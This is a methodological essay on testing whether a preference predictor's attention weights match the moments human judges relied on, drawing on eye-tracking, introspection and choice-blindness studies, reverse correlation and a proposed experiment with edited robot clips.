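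The evidence doesn't establish Krauss and Yairi's conclusion that their maps reflect the features that caused the players' decisions. A network trained to predict actions will use anything that predicts them, whether or not it caused them, just as a preference predictor can use a stall in a corner that usually comes before a flip. Agreement with gaze makes this less likely for some areas, but it can't test features that players use without looking at them, such as the car.

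Researchers can also train a model to attend where people look. In *Gaze-Regularized Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), the ten image patches a robot-control model attended to most covered 19% of human gaze. After training that rewarded agreement with gaze, the top ten covered 51%. Because that agreement was trained in, it is not independent evidence of what people relied on.

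### Predicted gaze that improves accuracy

Recording gaze is expensive, so some researchers predict it from the text instead. *Seeing Eye to AI* (Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues, 2024) introduced GazeReward, in which a separate network estimates how long a reader would look at each word. The reward model receives these estimates along with the text. With one base model, the best variant for each dataset raised accuracy on held-out preferences from 65.9% to 70.2% on OASST1 and from 54.7% to 62.3% on HelpSteer2.

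These gains do not show what the judges looked at. The gaze networks had learned from other people reading other texts, and they stayed fixed while the reward model learned. The predicted gaze g depends only on the text x, so

P(choice | x, g) = P(choice | x)

A reward model that already has the text cannot get new information about the judge from g. But g can still help by summarizing features of the text, such as which words are rare or hard to read, especially when the model has only about 6,000 pairs to learn from.

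The summary may not even describe readers of such responses well. In the *OASST-ETC* data, people spent significantly longer per word on rejected responses than on preferred ones. One of the two gaze networks used in GazeReward predicted a smaller difference. For responses that all annotators agreed on, it predicted no significant difference, although real readers still showed one.

*Leveraging Psychophysical Attentional Distribution for Gaze-Augmented Reward Modeling* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) extends GazeReward by spreading each word's predicted reading time over its neighbours, since readers take in some text on either side of the point they are looking at. The table shows average accuracy on OASST1 over six training runs.

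| Spread of predicted reading time | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (ordinary GazeReward) | 69.2% |
| Equal shares, one token to the left and four to the right | 70.2% |
| Bell-shaped, fixed, four times as wide on the right | 71.5% |
| Bell-shaped, one learned width for both sides | 74.2% |
| Bell-shaped, separate learned widths | 74.8% |

The learned widths averaged 0.8 tokens (words or pieces of words) on the left and 3.5 on the right. People reading English also take in more on the right, about 14 to 15 letters compared with 3 to 4 on the left. This similarity may not show that the model learned something about its judges. Inferring that from the widths is much the same as inferring it from attention weights, because the widths also came from training on preferences.

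Two results count against it. A symmetric spread did almost as well, and the difference was small compared with the variation between runs. On HelpSteer2, the learned spread was wider on the left (3.2 tokens) than on the right (1.9), which would implausibly imply that judges read that dataset backwards if the spread reflected their attention. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their model is not a direct estimate of human attention. They also suggest that smoothing makes the model less sensitive to errors in the predicted reading times, which could explain much of the gain even if the spread doesn't reflect judges' attention.

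A good control is to train a model on gaze recordings shuffled between examples. *Learning Grounded Reasoning from Human Gaze* (2026) does this with models that answer questions about charts and other images. The model trained on correctly matched recordings answered 55.9% of questions correctly, and its alignment with human gaze was 1.04 bits per fixation. The model trained on shuffled recordings had an alignment of only 0.01 bits per fixation but still answered 55.8% correctly. Accuracy therefore could not show which model attended where people look.

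### Looking is not the same as using

Even real gaze data from the judge in question is weak evidence of that judge's reasons. People can look straight at something and not use it, like the 12 radiologists who looked at the gorilla but didn't report it. A judge may watch the robot's legs for most of a clip because they move most, but choose based on whether the robot reached the goal.

People also use information they are not looking at. Guo and colleagues found that agents that gave great weight to distant rewards attended to the number of lives left in the game, while human players rarely looked at it. They attribute this to people remembering such information and needing to check it only occasionally. In the *OASST-ETC* data, readers did not fixate on about half of the words. A judge who sees the goal at the start of a clip may never look at it again, even if distance from the goal decides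 the choice. *Estimating Central, Peripheral, and Temporal Visual Contributions to Human Decision Making* (2026) distinguishes between what Atari players see directly, what they see at the edge of vision and what they saw earlier.

People also look longer at things that are difficult or unfamiliar. Readers spent more time per word on the rejected chatbot responses, even though the preferred ones had longer words on average. One plausible reason is that bad text is harder to read. In the image study, people looked slightly longer at the option they preferred, so a long look can accompany either approval or rejection. If a robot adopts a strange posture, a judge might stare at it to work out what is happening and then decide that it doesn't matter.

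The choice can also steer gaze, so where a judge looks may not show what made them reject a clip. Suppose a judge sees the robot flip at step 60 and immediately decides in favour of the slow walker playing beside it. If the judge's gaze then shifts to the preferred option, as in the cascade, they spend the rest of the clip watching the slow walker. The recording would show little gaze on the flipped robot after the flip, and a lot on a robot doing nothing remarkable.

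### Every frame gets the same time

Reading time can indicate which words got more attention because readers set their own pace, but a video plays at a fixed pace. In Kim and colleagues' segments, 100 steps last three seconds, so each step is on screen for 30 milliseconds. The readers' first fixations on a word lasted 340 milliseconds on average, long enough to cover about 11 steps.

A preference predictor's weight curve has one number per step. To compare gaze with it, a researcher needs a curve over time as well. One possibility is

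g(t) = d(t) / [d(1) + … + d(H)]

where d(t) is the total time the judge spends looking at the clip while step t is on the screen. If the judge watches the clip once without looking away, d(t) is 30 milliseconds at every step and g(t) is flat. The eye tracker can still say where on the screen the judge was looking, for example at the robot's body. But the judge may look at the body at step 40 and at step 60, and only one of those moments may have mattered.

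When two clips play side by side, a judge can look directly at only one at a time, so gaze gives some information about which moments of each clip they watched. A judge who was watching the rival from step 55 to step 70 probably didn't see the flip clearly, though they would have seen the robot on its back afterwards. Gaze can therefore make it unlikely that a judge relied on certain moments, but it can't show which of the remaining moments they relied on.

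One remedy is to let judges control the playback. According to *Efficiently Guiding Imitation Learning Agents with Human Gaze* (2020), the games in *Atari-HEAD* stopped at every frame until the player pressed a key, and ran at 20 frames per second if the player held one down. The time a player spent on each frame is therefore informative, and *CR-Eyes* (2026) compares these durations with those of a simulated player. If a judge with similar controls watches a clip once and then replays steps 50 to 69 twice, each of those 20 steps gets 2.1% of the viewing time and every other step gets 0.7%.

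This would give a much more useful curve, but it also changes the task. Kim and colleagues spent about four to seven seconds on a whole comparison. A judge who can go through a clip frame by frame may notice a leg passing through a wall that nobody would see at normal speed. But Guo and colleagues considered gaze at the games' normal 60 frames per second too rushed and inaccurate to be a useful reference. A sensible compromise would be to show each pair once at normal speed, ask for a provisional choice, and only then allow pauses and replays. A replay would still be ambiguous, because people also go back to things that confused them.

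Pupils widen with mental effort and arousal, so measuring their size can give information about timing without changing the playback. The *OASST-ETC* recordings include pupil size. But pupils also respond to brightness, and a widening takes roughly a second to peak, a third of a three-second clip. The measure would work better with longer clips in which the important events are well separated.

### A study that could test the weights

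The same people should provide both the gaze recordings and the choices that train the predictor, and they should watch the same kind of clips for both. Thirty people making 60 comparisons each, as in Papadopoulos and colleagues' experiment, would be enough for a first attempt. The predictor could train on 1,000 of these 1,800 comparisons, each of a different pair, which is the number Kim and colleagues used for each large maze. The other 800 could cover 80 new pairs, each judged by ten people. The researcher would then compare the predictor's attention weights with the judges' viewing curves on those 80 pairs.

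The comparison needs several baselines. If the gaze and weight curves both rise whenever the robot moves suddenly, they will agree even if neither has anything to do with the choice. The researcher should measure how much the robot moves at each step and check whether the weights still help to predict gaze after accounting for motion. The researcher should also control for position in the clip, because judges may replay endings more often and predictors may give late steps more weight whatever happens in them. The average weight curve from other clips would serve as a baseline for position. Two more baselines are the weights of an untrained predictor and those of a predictor trained on scripted labels, neither of which can have learned anything from these judges.

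Before comparing the curves, researchers should settle any choices that could improve the match, such as how much to smooth the curves or how long a delay to allow between an event and a reaction. Otherwise they could report the best of many comparisons, much as with the best-matching layer in *OASST-ETC*.

Agreement between judges sets the ceiling. In *Learning Grounded Reasoning from Human Gaze*, the model trained on the correct gaze reached 1.04 bits per fixation, while one half of the human participants predicted the other half at 1.97. The same approach works for viewing curves. Split the judges at random into two equal groups, average the curves within each, and call the correlation between the two averages ρ. Under the usual assumptions about noise, a curve that captured everything the judges have in common would have a correlation with the average of all the judges of about

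√(2ρ / (1 + ρ))

If ρ is 0.5, the ceiling is 0.82, and a weight curve with a correlation of 0.4 reaches about half of it. If ρ is only 0.1, the ceiling is 0.43, and a low correlation may be due more to the judges than to the predictor. Perhaps the judges rely on different moments, in which case a single weight curve per clip cannot describe them all.

Researchers could also test this by pairing the same clip with different clips. The Preference Transformer gives a clip the same weights whatever it is paired with. If judges replay a flip when the agent in the other clip stays upright but ignore it when that agent also falls, the weights cannot match the judges' attention in both cases.

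The most persuasive version would also vary the instructions, asking half of the judges to prefer whichever robot stays upright and the other half whichever gets closer to the goal, even if it falls. A separate predictor would learn from each group. If gaze and weights both moved from the flip to the final approach when the instructions changed, a shared response to the recording could not explain the shift, because both groups would see the same clips. That would be good evidence that the weights follow what judges attend to, although only changing a moment in the clip can show whether it affected the choice.

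A search of preprints found no study that tracked judges' eyes while they compared robot trajectories, let alone one that compared their gaze with a preference predictor's weights, though it may have missed one. Among the nearest work, *Learning User Preferences for Trajectories from Brain Signals* (2019) predicted preferences between robot movements from brain activity, but participants were told which reference movement to prefer, so the preferences were not their own. *Understanding Teacher Gaze Patterns for Robot Learning* (2019) reports that gaze helped a robot infer a reward from demonstrations, but the gaze came from people demonstrating a task rather than judging someone else's attempt.

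## Asking judges and changing what they see

When gaze data are not enough, a researcher can ask judges which moments they relied on. The researcher can also change a moment in the recording and see whether judges then choose differently. This test comes close to the definition of a decisive moment.

### Reasons collected along with choices

Several systems ask judges for a reason as well as a choice, mainly so that a predictor can learn more from each comparison. Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, showed people pairs of simulated car journeys. They asked which journey each person preferred and which of seven features, such as speed or distance to other cars, was most responsible. Their model assumes that the probability of naming feature f is proportional to

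exp(β · θ(f) · |Φ(f,A) − Φ(f,B)|)

where Φ(f,A) is the total of feature f over journey A, θ(f) is how much the person cares about that feature, and β is how reliably they answer. Ten students answered 20 questions of this kind and 20 that asked only for a preference. In new traffic situations, they preferred the driving learned from the richer answers 74% of the time.

These answers contain nothing about timing because each feature is a total over the whole journey, so a near miss at the start counts the same as one at the end. Asking for a reason may also change the choice. In a pilot study, people's choices fitted their estimated preferences much more closely when they were also asked the feature question. Basu and colleagues suggest this was because their method had picked easier pairs, which differed in only a few features. But participants also thought that naming features had made them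 better at comparing. A judge who expects to give a reason may look for something easy to name, such as a fall.

In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026) collected tags such as "safe clearance" and "shorter path" for 350 comparisons of a simulated off-road robot. Their model predicts the tags from a plain average of its internal summaries of all the steps, so each tag applies to the whole clip. The researchers did not ask judges about particular moments. Because comparisons do not determine the reward at each step, they penalised large or rapidly changing rewards. Adding the learned reward to the task's own reward raised the robot's success rate from 67.5% to 77.5%, but this result doesn't isolate the effect of the tags.

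Holk, Marta and Leite (2024) get closer to individual moments in *PREDILECT*. They recruited 43 people online and analysed data from 40. Each participant compared 20 pairs of videos of a robot moving past three people to a goal. Half of the participants also saw a text box asking why they preferred the video they chose, and they filled it in for 61% of the comparisons in which they had a preference. GPT-4 turned each comment into a feature, a positive or negative sentiment, and a high or low value. A search then found the stretch of the preferred clip where that feature was highest or lowest, and training raised or lowered the reward there.

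So the judges described a feature and an algorithm chose the moment, which could easily be the wrong one. One judge wrote "Did not hit a human", which GPT-4 turned into a positive comment about a large distance from people. The algorithm then looks for the stretch where the robot was farthest from anyone, although the judge was more likely thinking of the moment when it came closest. The search also covers only the preferred clip, so if a judge wrote that the rejected robot had fallen over, this method could not mark the fall.

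A robot trained with the comments reached a reward of just over 0.8, compared with about 0.6 for one trained on choices alone. The comments evidently contained useful information about what people wanted, but the higher reward doesn't show that the marked moments were the right ones. GPT-4 agreed with a human reader about the feature in 86% of cases and about the sentiment in 77%.

All three predictors add up rewards without learned attention weights, so none of these studies could compare the judges' reasons with a weight curve.

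### How far to trust a stated reason

Even a judge who marked the exact moment might be wrong about its influence. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, asked 52 shoppers which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked directly.

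A less famous experiment in the same paper is more relevant here because it changed what people judged. In it, 152 students read an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some read the full extract, and others read it without a description of the baby's messy crib, a description of the baby, or both. Leaving out a description changed the average rating of emotional impact by less than 0.1 on a seven-point scale. Yet 86% of the students who had read about the crib said that the description had increased the impact. Some of them may have been right, because the description could have reduced the impact for others and left the average almost unchanged. But nearly all of them could have been right only if it greatly reduced the impact for the few who remained.

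The students who had not read the descriptions predicted almost the same effects as the others reported. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people name whatever cause seems plausible, as an outsider would, rather than observing what influenced them. They expect such reports to be accurate when the real cause is conspicuous and plausible. A flip is both, so a judge who names it may well be right, but might also name it when something else determined the choice.

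These results may not generalise far. Nisbett and Wilson chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although they admit that their own predictions were no better than the participants' reports. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptical interpretations of the stocking experiment mistake what introspection is supposed to reveal. A shopper could, for instance, correctly report that the last pair seemed the softest without knowing that its position made it seem so. Similarly, a judge may know that a robot looked clumsy without knowing which moment gave that impression.

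Choice-blindness experiments test individual explanations. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed at the time in only 46 of 354 trials, or 13%. Counting every later sign of detection raised this to 26% at most.

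The explanations for swapped photographs were as detailed, emotional and confident as those for real choices. Some cited features that only the swapped-in face had, such as dark hair when the participant had chosen a blonde woman. Others fitted only the original choice, such as praise for the smile of a woman who looked solemn in the swapped-in photograph. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* repeated the experiment on computers in Singapore and found a similar detection rate of 17%.

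Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, found the same effect in a task much closer to preference labelling. Fifty online workers compared pairs of chatbot responses. After four of the comparisons, the next page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen and asked them to justify it. The workers noticed 9% of the 200 swaps. That page did not show the two responses side by side, so workers had to remember what they had chosen in order to notice a swap.

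The PREDILECT interface had a related weakness. It kept the chosen video on the screen while judges wrote, so they did not have to rely on memory. This probably produced more detailed comments, but judges could also replay the video and find a reason that had played no part in their choice.

These results show that a confident, specific reason can be unrelated to the choice it is supposed to explain, not that people's reasons for their real choices are usually wrong. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, doubt that participants are blind to the swaps. They measured the pupils of people choosing between photographs and found that swaps widened the pupils whether or not the person reported them. Participants also failed to report swaps that they had noticed. Some comparisons rest on few people, including one condition with only 11. If Grassi and colleagues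 are right, people know their own choices better than the original experiments suggested, but their stated reasons are little more reliable, because a participant who notices a swap and politely justifies it anyway still gives a reason unrelated to the choice.

### When reports are accurate

The best evidence that people can report what influenced them comes from Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. Their participants made 100 choices between two homes or two films, each described by nine attributes, and then reported the weight they had given each attribute. The researchers also estimated these weights from the choices. The average correlation between a person's reported and estimated weights was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of films. A group of 147 decision scientists had predicted,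 on average, a correlation of 0.44 for homes.

About half of the people choosing homes had used a single attribute, which is easy to report, but the correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82 when these people were excluded. People also knew more about their own choices than an outsider could infer. Observers who saw another person's choices and earned a bonus for describing them accurately reached correlations of only about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films.

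These participants had a labelled list of attributes, and the researchers told them at the start to pay attention to how they chose. They also described a general policy across 100 choices rather than the cause of any one choice. A judge of robots could plausibly report that falls mattered much more than speed, which would be a useful check on a predictor. But the same judge might not be able to report that the flip at step 60 mattered and the stall at step 45 did not.

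These results also show that a weighted sum of all the attributes best described only 40% of participants, while the others used shortcuts. If judges of recordings do the same, a preference predictor that always takes a weighted average may be the wrong model for many of them.

The comparison with observers would work well in a study of attention weights. Judges would mark the stretch of either clip that most affected their choice. Observers would watch the same clips, learn which one the judge had chosen, and mark the stretch they thought responsible. If the weights match the judges' marks no better than they match the observers' marks, this shows only that the weights fall on events people find plausible as reasons for the choice. Researchers who compare weight curves with recordings by eye are, like the observers, inferring what affected the judge.

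### Varying every moment at random

Experiments that change the recording do not depend on judges knowing what they relied on. In psychophysical reverse correlation, researchers vary each moment of a stimulus at random, collect many choices, and work out which variations went with which choice. *Response-locked classification image analysis of perceptual decision making in contrast detection* explains that response times alone usually can't reveal what information led to a decision.

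If s(t) is the random variation at moment t, the weight of that moment is

K(t) = E[s(t) | choice 1] − E[s(t) | choice 2]

where E[s(t) | choice 1] is the average variation at that moment over all trials that ended in choice 1. A researcher can also fit a regression:

log-odds of choice 1 = b(0) + b(1)·s(1) + … + b(T)·s(T)

Each b(t) then estimates how much a change at moment t shifts the log-odds while the other moments stay the same.

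Suppose a robot has ten chances to stumble in each clip, and a virtual coin flip decides each time whether it steps cleanly (s = 1) or stumbles (s = −1). Judges compare 1,000 such clips with the same rival and choose the robot 500 times. At moment 3, the robot stepped cleanly in 300 of the 500 chosen clips and 200 of the 500 rejected ones. The average of s is therefore 0.2 in the chosen clips and −0.2 in the rejected ones, and K(3) is the difference, 0.4. At moment 7, the counts are 255 and 245, so K(7) is 0.04. A clean step at moment 3 raises the robot's chance of winning the comparison from 40% to 60%, while one at moment 7 raises it from 49% to 51%.

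These weights measure causal effects, unlike a predictor's attention weights. A coin flip decided each stumble, so stumbles at moment 3 cannot be systematically correlated with anything else the judges disliked, except consequences of the stumble itself.

### When a judge decides early

Even so, K(t) may not show how much importance people give to what they see at each moment. Okazawa, Sha and colleagues (2018), in *Psychophysical reverse correlation reflects both sensory and decision-making processes*, applied the method to two kinds of sequence. Thirteen people watched randomly moving dots and reported the overall direction as soon as they were ready. Nine others watched a face whose eyes, nose and mouth varied independently about nine times a second, and decided which of two faces it resembled more.

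The eyes had the most influence on the judgments of faces. In both tasks, K(t) fell during the sequence, as if people gave less weight to later evidence. But the curves also fitted a model that gives evidence the same weight throughout, adds it up until the total reaches a limit, and then responds after a short delay. Letting the weights change over time did not significantly improve the fit, and constant weights described 12 of the 13 people in the first task and all nine in the second.

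An example with four moments shows how this can happen. Each moment is good (+1) or bad (−1) with equal probability. The judge keeps a running total, accepts the robot as soon as the total reaches 2, rejects it as soon as it reaches −2, and guesses if it reaches neither by the end. Half the time the first two moments agree, so the judge decides then and ignores the rest. Across the 16 possible sequences, K is 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 for the four moments in order. The last two moments appear half as important as the first two, although the judge counts every moment equally until deciding.

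This is only partly a distortion for our purposes. Okazawa and colleagues point out that the falling curve correctly describes how much later moments influence the choice, and a decisive moment is one that influences the choice. But the curve doesn't show that the judge is indifferent to endings. A late flip could likewise have a small average effect because many judges had already rejected the robot for being slow, even if all the undecided judges reacted strongly to it.

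Other features of the decision process also change the curve. Delays between deciding and responding make the last moments seem less important, while growing impatience makes later moments seem more important. Depending on how these combine, constant weights can produce a falling, rising or flat curve. The size of K(t) also depends on how much the researcher varies the stimulus. In the simplest version of the model,

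K(t) = 2σ²·w(t) / B

where w(t) is the true weight, σ² is the variance of the random variation and B is the amount of evidence needed for a decision. Making the variation larger at one moment therefore makes that moment seem more important.

In preference labelling, a judge normally answers after watching both clips, which hides when the judge decided. Letting judges respond while the clips are playing would help distinguish early decisions from low weights, as would showing clips of different lengths.

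### Four versions of the flipped robot

No published study appears to have shown edited recordings of a robot to judges and given the same versions to a preference predictor. A simulator makes this feasible because each replayed run produces both a video for the judge and joint readings for the predictor. The researcher would compare each version with the same slow walker. Each judge would see only one version, since someone who has seen the robot flip may guess the purpose of a clip in which it doesn't.

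The rival's score cancels out when only the robot's clip changes. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, an edit changes the predicted log-odds by

S(edited) − S(original)

and the researcher can compare this with the change in the log-odds of the judges' choices. The percentages below are invented, and show how often the judges and two predictors choose the robot over the slow walker.

| Version | Judges | Predictor A | Predictor B |
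|---|---|---|---|
| Flips at step 60 and stays down | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Flips at step 60, walking again by step 70 | 28% | 30% | 55% |
| Flips at step 20, walking again by step 30 | 30% | 28% | 58% |
| Never flips | 60% | 58% | 60% |

Removing the flip raises predictor B's log-odds by 1.79, the same amount as the judges', so B would look perfect if the researcher ran only that test. The shortened version shows that the judges object to the flip itself, while B mostly penalizes a robot for staying down. Moving the flip to step 20 makes little difference to the judges, so they do not seem to have made up their minds by then or to care much about when it happens.

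Suppose the attention weights of both predictors peak at step 60. The usual interpretation is right for A, since both its output and the judges' choices depend on the flip. B's peak also falls on the event that mattered to the judges, but B's output depends mainly on what comes afterwards. This match is a coincidence, so there is no reason to trust B's curve on the next recording.

The experiment therefore tests both links at once. If an edit at the peak changes the predictor's score but not the judges' choices, the link from predictor to judge has failed. If it changes the judges' choices but not the score, the link from weight to predictor has failed, even though the peak happens to mark a decisive moment. The experiment needs the same controls as an ablation: an edit of similar size at a step with a low weight, and a replay with a slightly different but equally good walk.

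### How many judgments it takes

To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two versions at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher needs roughly

n = 7.84 · [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

judgments of each version, where p and q are the true proportions of judges who choose the robot. Distinguishing 20% from 60% takes only 20 judgments per version. Distinguishing 20% from 28%, the effect of shortening the flip, takes about 440. Fortunately, ruling out predictor B doesn't require measuring that small effect precisely. B predicts 55% for the shortened version, and about 25 judgments would probably show that 55% is too high.

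A reasonable target is 100 judgments per version, or 400 per recording, which is enough to detect most differences of 20 percentage points. Twenty recordings would need 8,000 judgments, which would take 9 to 16 hours in total at the pace of Kim and colleagues' labelling. Recruitment is harder, because if each person may see only one version of each recording, the study needs 400 people who judge 20 clips each. If an average over the 20 recordings is enough, 20 people could together supply 100 judgments per version across all the recordings, though the study would need somewhat more because recordings and judges differ.

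Reverse correlation uses judgments more efficiently. If each of ten stretches of a clip has a 50% chance of containing a stumble, every judgment provides information about all ten. Detecting an effect of ten percentage points in any one stretch would take about 780 judgments, or 1,300 after correcting for testing all ten. Kim and colleagues collected a similar number, 1,000 comparisons, for each large maze. Clips with an average of five stumbles would look odd, but lowering the chance to 20% per stretch raises the 780 judgments to about 1,200. Separating the weights from early decisions takes more data. A few thousand trials were enough in simulations by Okazawa and colleagues.

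The researcher can run the same test on the predictor by giving it every randomised clip and applying the same regression to its predicted log-odds. This produces a second curve on the same scale as the judges', and the researcher can then compare the attention weights with both curves.

### What edited clips miss

An edit usually changes more than one thing. A robot that never flips also gets closer to the goal, so part of the rise from 20% to 60% may come from the extra distance. A version in which the robot keeps walking but gets no closer to the goal would help separate the effect of the flip from that of the distance.

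Redundancy is as much of a problem with judges as with predictors. If a judge would have rejected the robot either for flipping over or for wandering off course, the researcher has to remove each event separately from what the judge sees, and then both together. Even then, a judge who says "it flipped over" may be giving an honest and accurate reason for the choice, even though they would have made the same choice without the flip.

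The choice of rival also limits what the experiment can show. If the rival reaches the goal by step 40, almost nobody may choose the flipping robot in any version, and the flip will seem not to matter. It's best to pick a rival that makes the comparison fairly close, and to repeat the test with a different rival.

The percentages are also averages over people. A rise from 20% to 60% could mean that two in five judges care only about the flip, or that it shifts everyone's opinion somewhat. Asking each judge about their general priorities, as Morris and colleagues did, would help tell these apart. If removing the flip has a much larger effect among judges who say that falls matter most to them, the result supports what they say and shows that the judges differ.

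Finally, edits can test only the events that someone thinks of changing. Inserting random stumbles can show when a stumble matters, but not that some judges reacted to a leg passing through a wall. A judge's comment about the leg would be weak evidence that the glitch affected the choice, but a good reason to make a version in which the leg stays on the right side of the wall.
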